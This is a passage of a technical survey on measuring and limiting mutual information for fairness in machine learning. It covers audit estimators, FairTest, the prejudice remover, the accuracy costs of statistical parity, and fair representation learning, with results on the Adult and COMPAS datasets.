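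The chi-squared approximation is poor when many cells contain only a few people. A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels across the sample, keeps the predictions fixed, and recalculates the mutual information. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of results at least as high as the original, or the probability that a fair model would produce an association at least this strong. To test equalized odds, the auditor shuffles labels only among people with the same true outcome.

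### Corrections and confidence intervals

The obvious correction is to subtract the expected bias. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives this bias as d/(2N), where d is the number of degrees of freedom. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends a corrected estimate to avoid false positives when testing for independence, especially in samples of up to 200. The G-test does not need this correction because the distribution it uses already allows for the bias. Correction matters more when an auditor reports the amount of mutual information or compares it between datasets.

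The correction formula becomes unreliable when the table has too many cells for the data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a neural network study unrelated to fairness, applied it to tables of very different sizes. With few cells relative to the data, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. With many, it averaged 3.7 bits, and some corrected values were below −3 bits, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

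The correction can also fail less visibly. Suppose an auditor divides 1,000 people into 500 subgroups of two, and a fair model selects each person with probability one half. The true mutual information is zero, but in about half of the subgroups both people get the same decision by chance, so the plug-in estimate is about 0.5 bits. The correction subtracts 0.36 bits and leaves 0.14, nearly five times the value in the hiring example.

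Another option is to shuffle the data repeatedly and subtract the average mutual information after shuffling from the original estimate. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of brain recordings, used 100 shuffles and found that the method works best when the true value is low and somewhat underestimates high values. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, also on neural recordings, reports a severe underestimate in one simulation. This happens because shuffling spreads the data over combinations that rarely occur in the original, and a more spread-out distribution is harder to sample. It should be a minor problem in most fairness audits, where the disparities are small in bits and shuffling changes the table little.

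A confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. For the hiring example, a 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05 bits, while the interval for the parity gap runs from 14 to 26 points. The first is proportionally much wider because mutual information grows with the square of the gap. The usual method of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails near zero, where the estimates follow a skewed distribution. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate on random resamples of the data, also needs care because each resample adds the upward bias a second time.

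To show that a disparity is small, an auditor needs the upper end of the interval to be low. A non-significant test result is not enough, since it may only reflect a small sample.

### FairTest

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built these ideas into *FairTest*, an auditing tool that searches a dataset for subpopulations in which an algorithm's output is associated with a sensitive attribute. For categorical data, it measures the association by dividing mutual information by the smaller of H(A) and H(Ŷ), so the earlier firm that hires everyone in one of three groups and nobody in the others scores 1, not 0.58.

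In one test, Tramèr and colleagues simulated an online pricing scheme like that of Staples, an office supplies retailer that often gave discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. The Wall Street Journal had found that lower-income customers tended to pay more. The simulated customers were based on US census data, and income was the sensitive attribute.

| Population | People | Paid the higher price: income under $50,000 | Paid the higher price: income of $50,000 or more | p-value | Normalised mutual information (confidence interval) |
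|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 494,436 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| White people in California | 23,532 | 7.8% | 4.4% | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Black men in New York | 2,198 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 to 0.098 |

The national result has a very small p-value, but the difference is less than half a percentage point. Ranking by p-value would put it above the result for Black men in New York, among whom lower-income customers were about five times as likely to pay the higher price. FairTest therefore uses p-values only to discard associations that could be due to chance. It ranks the rest by the lower end of the confidence interval, which favours disparities that are large and well supported.

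Searching through many subpopulations creates another upward bias, since the search picks out those where chance has exaggerated the disparity. FairTest searches one part of the data and tests what it finds on another, correcting for the number of tests. In the pricing simulation, it found 224 candidate subpopulations, and 100 passed the test. It reported 21, leaving out any subpopulation whose disparity was no stronger than that of a larger population containing it.

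Tramèr and colleagues checked the method by planting disparities in data on about a million artificial users. FairTest reliably found strong disparities affecting a few hundred people and reported no disparities beyond those planted. It often missed weak disparities in small groups.

They also used mutual information to audit the Adult data, but on recorded incomes rather than a model's predictions. The normalised mutual information between sex and income was between 0.038 and 0.054 for everyone tested. Among people with more education, where 24% of women and 54% of men had high incomes, it was between 0.052 and 0.088.

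For numerical variables, such as a patient's age and a health model's error, FairTest uses ordinary correlation instead of mutual information, which Tramèr and colleagues consider hard to measure for such variables. They accept that a correlation of zero does not imply independence.

### Continuous scores

If a model's scores are continuous, hardly any two people have the same one, so counting how often each score occurs is useless. An auditor can sort the scores into bins, but must choose how many. Binning can only lose information about the group, by the data processing inequality, so too few bins will hide disparities, but too many inflate the estimate. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* shows in simulations that this upward bias rises with the number of bins and falls with the number of samples. With 1,000 people in two groups, the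 expected bias is 0.014 bits for 20 bins and 0.071 bits for 100.

Steinberg and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict A from the score. If ρ(a|s) is the probability it gives to group a for someone with score s, the estimate is

I(A;score) ≈ (1/N) Σ ln [ρ(a_i|s_i)/π_{a_i}],

where the sum runs over the people in the sample and π is the share of each person's own group. The estimate is high if the score helps the classifier to assign a high probability to people's actual groups. In the earlier example with three score bands, 80% of the high band belonged to group 1. A good classifier would give each group 1 member in that band a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, which contributes log₂ 1.6, or 0.68 bits. A group 2 member in the same band contributes −1.32 bits. The average over all 1,000 people is 0.091 bits, the exact answer.

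The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distributions, and the audited model can be a black box. With a second classifier, the method can be extended to equalized odds by comparing how well the true outcome predicts the group with and without the score.

In simulations with 1,000 people, Steinberg and colleagues tested their classifiers on people left out of training. When the score was independent of the group, the normalised estimates were slightly below zero, at −0.015 in one case. Negative values arise because a classifier that has learned chance patterns predicts new people's groups slightly worse than the group shares alone would. Testing the classifier on its own training data removes the negative values, but the chance patterns then count as information and raise the estimate.

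### Why a lower bound cannot certify fairness

An imperfect classifier underestimates the mutual information. As in the equation behind InfoFair, the true value is the classifier's estimate plus a correction for its errors. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, write this correction as the average divergence of the true probabilities from the classifier's, which is never negative and which the auditor cannot observe. They consider this kind of estimate impractical in general because it requires P(A), which is usually unknown. In a fairness audit, P(A) is just the group shares, which are known, but the correction is still unknown.

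The error can be as large as the mutual information itself. In the earlier example, group 1 scored 0.4 or 0.6 and group 2 scored 0.1 or 0.9, so the score carried 1 bit of information about group membership. Logistic regression on the score can only learn that one group becomes more likely as the score rises. Neither group does here, so it gives everyone a probability of one half and the estimate is zero. A classifier that also used the distance from 0.5 would give an estimate of 1 bit.

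A lower bound well above zero is therefore good evidence of disparity, but one near zero may mean either that the score is fair or that the classifier is weak. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are hard to tell apart and suggest inspecting plots of the data.

A better classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, the tenth decimal place of the score could be even for everyone in group 1 and odd for everyone in group 2. An auditor who checked for this pattern would find it immediately, but there are endlessly many such patterns, and some fit any sample by chance. No finite sample can rule them all out unless the auditor assumes that the score distributions are smooth. Decisions are easier to certify because they have few possible values, so an auditor can count how often each occurs in each group. If a firm uses one fixed threshold and discards the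 scores, an upper confidence limit on I(A;Ŷ) is enough.

### Neural estimators and their limits

Representations with hundreds of dimensions are harder still. Guo and colleagues note that older methods based on nearest neighbours or smoothing work reasonably well in a few dimensions but poorly in many. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network f to maximise

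average of f(a,z) over real pairs − ln [average of e^{f(a,z)} over shuffled pairs].

A real pair is a person's own group and representation, and a shuffled pair combines one person's group with another person's representation. With unlimited data, the estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information for any function f, and the best f makes the two equal.

With limited data, the exponential makes the second average hard to estimate, because a few very rare pairs can dominate it and a sample will usually not contain them. Guo and colleagues report that the variance of such estimators grows exponentially with the true mutual information. InfoNCE, a more stable alternative, compares each real pair with a batch of others, but its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

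McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every method has a limit of this kind. Suppose a method produces a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, from N ≥ 50 samples, its result will be at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. The reason is that a sample cannot distinguish a distribution with an enormous number of rare values from one with about N² of them. A bound that is safe for the second, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N, must be just as low for the first. They also found an error in the proof of MINE's claimed guarantee on the amount of data it needs.

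This limit has almost no bearing on fairness audits with few groups. For 1,000 people, the limit is 18.8 nats. I(A;Z) cannot exceed H(A), which is 0.69 nats for two equal groups, however complicated Z is. H(A) would reach 18.8 nats only with about 150 million groups of equal size. Rare pairs are also less of a problem, because the ratio the network must learn, P(a|z)/P(a), is at most 2 for two equal groups and at most 100 for a group that makes up 1% of the population. However, the theorem does not make small estimates accurate, and because it concerns only lower bounds, it does not help certify that a representation is fair.

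McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, each estimated from a model's prediction error. If the first entropy is H(A), which an auditor can calculate from the group shares, this is the same as Steinberg and colleagues' method.

### Other measures of dependence

Several other measures are also zero only under independence. The chi-squared divergence is

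χ² = Σ [P(a,y) − P(a)P(y)]² / [P(a)P(y)].

It is 0.04 in the hiring example. Multiplying it by N gives the chi-squared test statistic, which is 40 in this example, compared with 40.3 for G.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, use this measure under the name exponential Rényi mutual information. Their formula as printed gives 1 + χ², which equals 1 for a fair model, but the extra constant doesn't affect training. They prefer it to mutual information because it is an upper bound on several other measures and has a training algorithm that provably converges using small batches of data.

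Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of A can have with any function of Ŷ. It detects relationships that ordinary correlation misses. In the example where one group has scores of 0.4 or 0.6 and the other has scores of 0.1 or 0.9, the ordinary correlation between group and score is zero, but the correlation between group and the score's distance from 0.5 is perfect. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, calculate maximal correlation for categorical data by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation. For continuous variables, they criticise an earlier method that computes χ² over a grid, because the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

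| Measure | Hiring example | Scores of 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.1 or 0.9 | Zero only under independence? | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.029 bits | 1 bit | Yes | Counts, or a trained classifier |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.04 | 1 | Yes | Counts; suits small training batches |
| Maximal correlation | 0.2 | 1 | Yes | Matrix decomposition for categories |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.2 | 0 | No | Simple averages |

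With two groups or two possible predictions, χ² is the square of the maximal correlation, so both measures always rank models in the same order. With more than two of each, maximal correlation reflects only the strongest relationship, while χ² adds up all of them. Lee and colleagues note that when the dependence is weak, mutual information in nats is about half of χ², so for small disparities the choice between them is mainly a matter of convenience.

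For larger disparities, χ² and mutual information can produce different rankings. With groups of equal size, selection rates of 67% and 33% have a slightly higher χ² than rates of 20% and 0% (0.116 against 0.111), but less mutual information (0.085 bits against 0.108). Using χ² does not avoid the sampling bias either. In the audit with 50 subgroups, a fair model would have an average χ² of 0.049, higher than the 0.04 in the hiring example.

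### Fairness on new data

An estimate from the training data is also less reliable if the model was trained to make that estimate small, because the model may have equalised chance features of that sample. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested this by training neural networks on the COMPAS and Adult data with several fairness methods. They measured the difference between the groups' average predictions, not mutual information. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the disparity was larger on new people than in training for every method, especially with little training data. With some fairness methods, this increase was twice as large as with ordinary training.

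Their theory links the discrepancy to the sizes of the groups. With n₀ and n₁ training examples from the two groups, and n in total, one of their upper limits on it is

√( (n/2) · E[(1/(n₀+2) + 1/(n₁+2))²] · I(W;V) ),

where W stands for the model's weights and V for the features and group labels in its training data. I(W;V) measures how much the model has memorised, and is unrelated to I(A;Ŷ). For the same amount of memorisation, the limit is about 21 times as high for groups of 990 and 10 as for two groups of 500.

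This suggested the simple remedy of drawing half of each training batch from each group. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between men's and women's average predictions on new COMPAS data.

| Method | 250 training examples: ordinary batches | 250: balanced batches | 2,500 training examples: ordinary batches | 2,500: balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap itself | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
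| Penalty on a kernel measure of dependence | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Laakom and colleagues describe the improvement as an order of magnitude. That is true of the first two methods with 2,500 examples, but not of the prejudice remover, Kamishima and colleagues' method based on mutual information. Its gap hardly fell with balanced batches and did not fall with more data, so overfitting was probably not its main problem, and the penalty may have been too weak.

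Testing a model on people left out of training reveals overfitting, but only if they come from the same population as the people it will be used on. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn cite research in which models trained to predict income fairly in one US state were less accurate and less fair in others, and they found the same in their own experiments. An auditor in the first state could have had a large sample, an unbiased estimate and a narrow confidence interval, and still have learned little about how fair the model would be in another state.

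## Training models to reduce mutual information

InfoFair and MIFair, described earlier, both add a mutual information penalty to the usual training loss. In its simplest form, the objective is

prediction loss + η·I(A;Ŷ),

where η is the penalty weight. At η = 0 this is ordinary training, and a higher η makes the model give up more accuracy for the same reduction in mutual information.

Close to parity, a mutual information penalty shrinks the parity gap Δ gradually as its weight η increases, while a penalty on the gap itself can remove it completely. Suppose the groups are the same size, the firm hires half of all applicants, and reducing the gap raises the loss at a constant rate of 0.1 nats per unit of Δ. Mutual information is then about Δ²/2 nats, and the objective is lowest at Δ = 0.1/η. A weight of 1 leaves a gap of 10 percentage points and a weight of 10 leaves 1 point, but no finite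 weight removes the gap completely. If the penalty is η·Δ, any weight above 0.1 removes the gap, and any weight below 0.1 has no effect on it. Both penalties are zero for a model that selects nobody, so neither rules out that solution.

### The prejudice remover

Kamishima and colleagues built the first of these methods on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a score between 0 and 1. Their prejudice remover works as follows:

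1. It gives each group its own set of feature weights.
2. It averages the scores within each group to estimate P(Ŷ=1|a), and over everyone to estimate P(Ŷ=1).
3. It calculates the prejudice index from these averages and multiplies it by η.
4. It adds the usual loss and a standard penalty on large weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the total, starting from an ordinary logistic regression for each group.

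The averaging in step 2 replaced an approximation from their 2011 paper, which calculated a single score for each group from its members' average features. The approximation turned out to be poor.

The penalty is equally sensitive to every score in a group. A small increase in one person's score changes the penalty in proportion to the log-odds of the group's mean score minus the log-odds of the overall mean. If group 1 has a mean score of 0.6, group 2 has 0.4 and the overall mean is 0.5, this difference is 0.405 for everyone in group 1 and −0.405 for everyone in group 2. Training thus pushes group 1's scores down and group 2's up. How far each score moves depends on how the change affects the prediction loss.

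Because each group has its own weights, the model needs a person's group as an input for each decision. It therefore uses direct prejudice, as defined earlier, to reduce indirect prejudice.

The table shows the 2012 results on 16,281 Adult records, averaged over five-fold cross-validation. The gap is men's selection rate minus women's. The last column is the prediction's mutual information with gender divided by its mutual information with the true income class, so lower is better.

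| Method | Accuracy | Gap, points | Normalised prejudice index | Information about gender per unit about income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 | 0.052 | 0.21 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 85.0% | 18.4 | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 | 0.042 | 0.19 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 | 0.024 | 0.16 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.39 |
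| Calders and Verwer's method | 81.3% | −0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 |

Calders and Verwer's method trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group, then adjusts the models' group-specific class frequencies in small steps until the gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions is close to zero. It was more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15 or 30 and had a smaller gap.

### A reconstruction of the result at η = 30

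Between η = 5 and η = 30, the gap fell by 93% but the normalised index fell by only 60%. Accuracy at η = 30 was barely above the 76% that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Both facts suggest the model was selecting almost nobody.

The following calculation is a reconstruction, since the 2012 paper does not give the selection rates. About a third of the records are women's. Suppose the model selected 1% of men and no women. The gap would be 1 point, as published. The overall selection rate would be 0.67%, so in bits

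H(Ŷ) = 0.0578, H(Ŷ|A) = 2/3 × 0.0808 = 0.0539, and I(A;Ŷ) = 0.0039.

With H(A) = 0.918, the normalised index is

0.0039 / √(0.918 × 0.0578) = 0.017,

which also matches. If everyone selected really had a high income, accuracy would be 77.0%, against the published 76.9%. The index stays fairly high because H(Ŷ), in the denominator, is very small.

The reconstruction does not match one published figure, the distance between the predictions' and the labels' joint distributions with gender, which measures how far the predictions depart from the labels. The reconstruction gives 0.31, but the published average is 0.19. The gap can be positive or negative, so gaps in opposite directions may have partly cancelled when the results were averaged, and the model may have stopped selecting people in only some of the five runs.

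Later results make the general explanation more plausible. In 2017 experiments on a slightly different version of Adult, Kamishima and colleagues report that the prejudice remover at η = 30 selected only 5% of people, although 23.5% had high incomes. Of the people it selected, 98.6% did have high incomes, but it missed 79% of high earners. At weights above 100, it put everyone in the same class.

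### Does the penalty favour fairer features?

Kamishima and colleagues argue that their method has an advantage over Calders and Verwer's because it can rely less on features that depend on the group. They tested this on 20,000 artificial records with two features. The first is a random number ε, independent of the group. The second is ε + 1 in one group and ε − 1 in the other. The true class is favourable when the features add up to at least zero.

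Without a penalty, the learned weights on both features were about 11.3. At η = 150, they were 55.3 and −53.0 in one group and 56.1 and −54.1 in the other. The second weight is slightly smaller in size than the first, which the paper interprets as evidence that training pushes the model to ignore the second feature.

The published weights do not support this. Within each group, the second feature is the first plus a constant, so only the sum of the two weights and the total constant affect the score. The scores, before conversion to a probability, are about 2.3ε − 0.6 in one group and 2.0ε − 0.5 in the other. The model in effect sets nearly the same cut-off on ε for both groups and selects about 40% of each. Penalised training might still favour fairer features when there is a real choice between features, but this experiment cannot show it. The results also became unstable above η = 200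 because the objective has many local minima where training can get stuck.

### Penalising actual decisions

The prejudice remover controls the groups' average scores, so it targets the model-based independence discussed earlier. For actual independence, Kamishima and colleagues convert each score to a decision using a threshold of one half, then calculate mutual information from the decisions. A small change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so this penalty has no useful gradient. They therefore used Powell's method, a search procedure that needs only the value of the objective.

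They compared the two versions on Adult (15,696 people) and a Dutch census (60,420), with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table also includes their extension of reject-option classification, which adds a constant to each group's scores to equalise the selection rates. This is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap, points | Adult: selected | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap, points | Dutch: selected |
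|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without gender | 86.2% | 17.2 | 18.5% | 81.9% | 17.1 | 42.2% |
| Original prejudice remover | 81.4% | 5.6 | 5.0% | 79.0% | 16.1 | 32.0% |
| Prejudice remover on decisions | 82.8% | 0.8 | 24.1% | 71.6% | 0.1 | 63.5% |
| Separate group thresholds | 84.0% | 0.0 | 16.9% | 77.8% | 0.1 | 43.3% |

On the Dutch data, the original penalty hardly reduced the gap, while the penalty on decisions eliminated it but lowered accuracy by 10 points. The weights were very different, 30 for the original penalty and 10,000 for the penalty on decisions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the definitions. However, a much higher weight on the original penalty would have made the model put everyone in one class.

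Separate thresholds did better than either version of the prejudice remover on Adult. On the Dutch data, they achieved the same small gap as the penalty on decisions and were 6 points more accurate. These results give little reason to prefer a mutual information penalty if a developer wants parity in yes-or-no decisions and is allowed to use group membership when making them.

### The accuracy cost when base rates differ

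Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the groups have different base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under statistical parity the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates.

In the mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones repay on time. Suppose the bank approves the same fraction q of each group. If q is not 33%, the number of experienced workers it approves differs from the number who would repay, and the bank makes at least that many errors. The error rate is therefore at least |0.33 − q| for experienced workers and, by the same reasoning, at least |q − 0.10| for young ones. The two error rates add up to at least 0.23 for any q.

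If the model has a parity gap of Δ, the minimum falls to the difference in base rates minus Δ. This can be combined with the earlier lower bound on mutual information. For groups of equal size and a limit of ε nats,

error₁ + error₂ ≥ |b₁ − b₂| − √(2ε),

where b₁ and b₂ are the base rates. Because of the square root, a small allowance makes a large difference. Raising the limit from zero to 0.01 bits lowers the minimum by about 12 percentage points.

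Zhao and Gordon also give a version for representations that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for two groups of equal size is the same as mutual information:

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½(√I(A;Y) − √I(A;Z))²,

provided that Z carries no more information about the group than Y does. This version is much weaker. Men and women in the Adult data have base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%, so under parity the first bound requires errors of at least 19.7 points in total. With groups of equal size and the same base rates, the second requires only about 2 points.

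They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset against an adversary that tried to predict gender from the network's features. At an adversary weight of 5, the parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, while overall error rose only from 15.7% to 16.6%. At a weight of 50, the gap was 2.8 points and the error 20.1%. The two groups' error rates added up to 27.5 points without an adversary and 36.0 at the highest weight, where the theorem's lower bound was only 16.9. The results are consistent with the theorem, but the bound was too low to explain the rise in errors.

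They also prove that representations with similar distributions in both groups help equalise error rates, if the best decision rule is similar for both groups and the labels contain little noise. Results on Adult provide little support for this, as the difference between the groups' error rates fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the adversary at its highest weight.

All these errors are measured against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, lower measured accuracy can be an improvement. Kamishima and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of artificial datasets in which they knew both a fair label and a biased one, and trained models only on the biased labels.

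| Method | Accuracy on biased labels | Accuracy on fair labels | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.4% | 89.4% | 18.9 |
| Original prejudice remover | 92.8% | 92.0% | 3.3 |
| Prejudice remover on decisions | 92.4% | 90.6% | 2.0 |
| Separate group thresholds | 93.3% | 92.2% | 1.2 |

Every fairness method in the table predicted the biased labels less accurately than ordinary training did, but predicted the fair labels more accurately. However, the simulation made the fair label independent of the group, as statistical parity assumes. In real data, nobody can check this assumption without knowing the fair labels.

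### The pull towards the majority's pattern

Zhao and Gordon's theorem gives a lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates but doesn't determine which group has more errors. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, show that under certain conditions all the errors occur in the smaller group.

The reason is that errors on a small group have little effect on the average. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men. Suppose a model could predict income perfectly but had to satisfy parity. If it selected 31% of both groups, matching the men's base rate, about 20% of women would get wrong predictions, which is 6.5% of everyone. If it selected 11% of both, matching the women's, 20% of men would get wrong predictions, which is 13% of everyone. A rate in between would give an intermediate total, so the most accurate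 choice is to match the majority's base rate exactly.

Their first theorem makes this precise under three conditions. One group makes up more than half of the population, with a share of ½ + δ. The features and group together determine the true outcome without error. And the model is the most accurate of all possible rules, including random ones, that keep the chosen measure of disparity at or below ε. If the measure is their version of the parity gap, which adds up each group's deviations from the overall distribution, then every group's predictions lie within a total variation distance of

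ε(1 + 1/(2δ))

from the majority's true outcomes. At ε = 0, every group's predictions have exactly the same distribution as the majority's outcomes.

For a limit of ε nats on mutual information, they prove the weaker result that the average distance over groups, weighted by their shares, is at most

(1 + 1/(2δ))·√(2ε).

If the majority makes up 80% of people and the limit is 0.01 bits, the average distance is at most 0.31. The proof uses the constant in Pinsker's inequality for the L1 distance, but the paper defines total variation as half the L1 distance, so correcting the constant halves the bound to 0.16. An average of 0.16 still allows a distance of up to 0.78 for the 20% minority, because mutual information puts less weight on small groups. The theorem therefore restricts the predictions for a small minority much less under a mutual information limit than under a limit on the gap.

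The condition that features determine the outcome is unrealistic for income or reoffending. Lei and colleagues offer an alternative, in which the features consist of one part determined by the group and another that is independent of the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome. But for a yes-or-no outcome with unequal base rates, the second part must also be independent of the outcome, so the features would help predict the outcome only by identifying the group. The theory explains the pull towards the majority but does not establish how strong that pull is in realistic data.

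Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They sampled each dataset so that one group made up 80% of the sample, then trained neural networks with and without a penalty on the parity gap. The last row for each dataset includes their remedy, explained below.

| Dataset and training | Majority predicted positive | Minority predicted positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no penalty | 26.0% of men | 7.7% of women | 85.1% |
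| Adult, gap penalty | 25.0% | 22.7% | 83.2% |
| Adult, gap penalty and remedy | 16.6% | 15.4% | 82.5% |
| COMPAS, no penalty | 54.0% of non-white defendants | 25.3% of white defendants | 68.0% |
| COMPAS, gap penalty | 53.7% | 51.0% | 66.8% |
| COMPAS, gap penalty and remedy | 38.4% | 37.5% | 66.0% |

A positive prediction means a high income in Adult and reoffending in COMPAS. In both datasets, the majority's rate of positive predictions hardly changed, while the minority's moved almost all the way to it. On COMPAS, the penalty doubled the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend and reduced overall accuracy by only 1.2 points.

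Lei and colleagues also trained models with a mutual information penalty, and their charts show the same tendency as the penalty's weight increases. The clearest figures come from CelebA, where the task was to predict gender and the groups were blond people (80%) and everyone else. Most blond celebrities in the photographs are women. The model labelled 57.3% of the non-blond people as female without the penalty and 98.8% with it. The paper describes overall accuracy as almost unchanged, but this shift changes at least 8% of all predictions, and most of the changed labels are probably wrong.

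Their remedy is to change how much each group counts during training. The method looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst group shares within a set distance of the real ones:

min over models, max over group shares Q near P(A), of [loss under Q + λ·disparity].

Training alternates between improving the model and shifting weight to the group that currently has the higher loss. In the simplified example with perfect predictions, giving men and women equal weight makes every shared selection rate between 11% and 31% equally good, so training no longer pushes the shared rate towards the men's rate.

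In the experiments, the remedy moved both groups' rates to about halfway between their original values and reduced accuracy by less than 1 point. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the predictions are used. The remedy brings predictions closer to women's recorded incomes, but a bank that lends to people predicted to have high incomes would then approve 15.4% of women instead of 22.7%, and 16.6% of men instead of 25.0%.

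The pull also matters in federated learning. Lei and colleagues divided Adult data among four organisations, one with 80% women and the others with 20%. With a gap penalty, the shared model was 74.8% accurate for the first organisation, which would have done better training a fair model alone (79.0%). The remedy raised the shared model's accuracy there to 79.3%. Lei and colleagues conclude that the remedy beats training alone, but it did so in only one of their four comparisons. In the two comparisons on CelebA, the organisation with the unusual mix still did slightly better alone.

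### Limiting the information in a representation

The methods so far penalise the predictions of a single model. Gupta and colleagues instead train a representation Z that carries little information about the group A, so that their theorem limits the parity gap of any decision based on Z. To guarantee that I(A;Z) is small, they need an upper bound on it, and an adversary gives only a lower bound.

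Their bound starts from the fact that Z is made from a person's data X and random noise. Once X is known, Z reveals nothing more about the group, so the chain rule gives

I(A;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|A).

The first term measures all the information Z retains about the person's data, and the second measures what it retains about differences between people in the same group. Subtracting a lower bound on the second from an upper bound on the first gives an upper bound on I(A;Z).

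For the first term, they compare each person's distribution of Z with a fixed normal distribution. The average divergence between them is always at least I(X;Z). For the second, they use a contrastive estimate, in which a function learns to use a person's data to pick out that person's representation from those of others in the same group. The better it does this, the more information Z must contain about individuals. Earlier methods often estimated this term by training a decoder to reconstruct X, which requires a good model of the entire dataset.

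The full objective is to maximise

I(Y;Z|A) − β·I(A;Z),

where β sets the strength of the fairness penalty. The first term rewards information about the outcome within each group. Rewarding I(Y;Z) instead would create a conflict when base rates differ, because part of what predicts the outcome is group membership itself. In their comparison on Adult, the conditional version lowered the gap sharply with only a slight loss of accuracy, while the unconditional one lost much more. Its drawback is that it can also reward information that is useful only to someone who knows the person's group.

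For their main results, Gupta and colleagues doubled the contrastive term because this worked better, but the penalty is then no longer an upper bound on I(A;Z). Suppose the bound on the first term is 3.2 nats and the contrastive estimate of the second is 2.7. Without doubling, the penalty is 3.2 − 2.7 = 0.5 nats, a valid upper bound. With doubling, it is 3.2 − 5.4 = −2.2 nats, which cannot be an upper bound because mutual information is never negative. The theorem still applies to the true I(A;Z), but the value of the training penalty doesn't show how large I(A;Z) could be.

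They tested the method on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on the Heritage Health data, which cover about 51,000 patients in nine age groups. The health task was to predict the Charlson index, an indicator of ten-year survival. For each representation, they trained new classifiers five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap. The table summarises the whole range of trade-offs each method could reach, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

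| Method | Approach | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Contrastive information bound | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| MIFR | Information bound and adversary | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| CVIB | Information bound with reconstruction | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | Adversary | 0.155 | Two groups only |
| MaxEnt-ARL | Adversary | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | Adversary | 0.087 | 0.156 |

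Their method had the best score on both datasets, although MIFR was competitive on Adult at small gaps. Exploring different trade-offs also takes little compute. Starting from one trained model and changing β in small steps produced 30 models in 780 passes through the data. The results were as good as those from training all 30 from scratch, which needed 6,000 passes.

The experiments also showed a weakness in two of the adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting. A classifier trained directly on their representations could not predict the sensitive attribute, but the same kind of classifier could predict it easily after standard scaling, a routine step that gives each feature a mean of zero and a variance of one. Some of these representations led to larger parity gaps than a model trained without regard for fairness, although a developer who checked only the original adversary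 would have judged them fair.

### The most useful representation under an average limit

How useful a representation can be under a given limit is a separate question from how to train one. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* looks for the Z with the highest I(Y;Z), subject to

I(A;Z) ≤ ε and I(X;Z) ≤ r.

The second limit forces Z to be a compressed version of the data. The paper proves that

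I(Y;Z) ≤ min{H(Y|A) + ε, H(Y|X) + r}.

The first part follows from the chain rule. Z's information about the outcome is at most its information about the group and outcome together, which is I(A;Z) + I(Y;Z|A). The first term is at most ε, and the second is at most H(Y|A).

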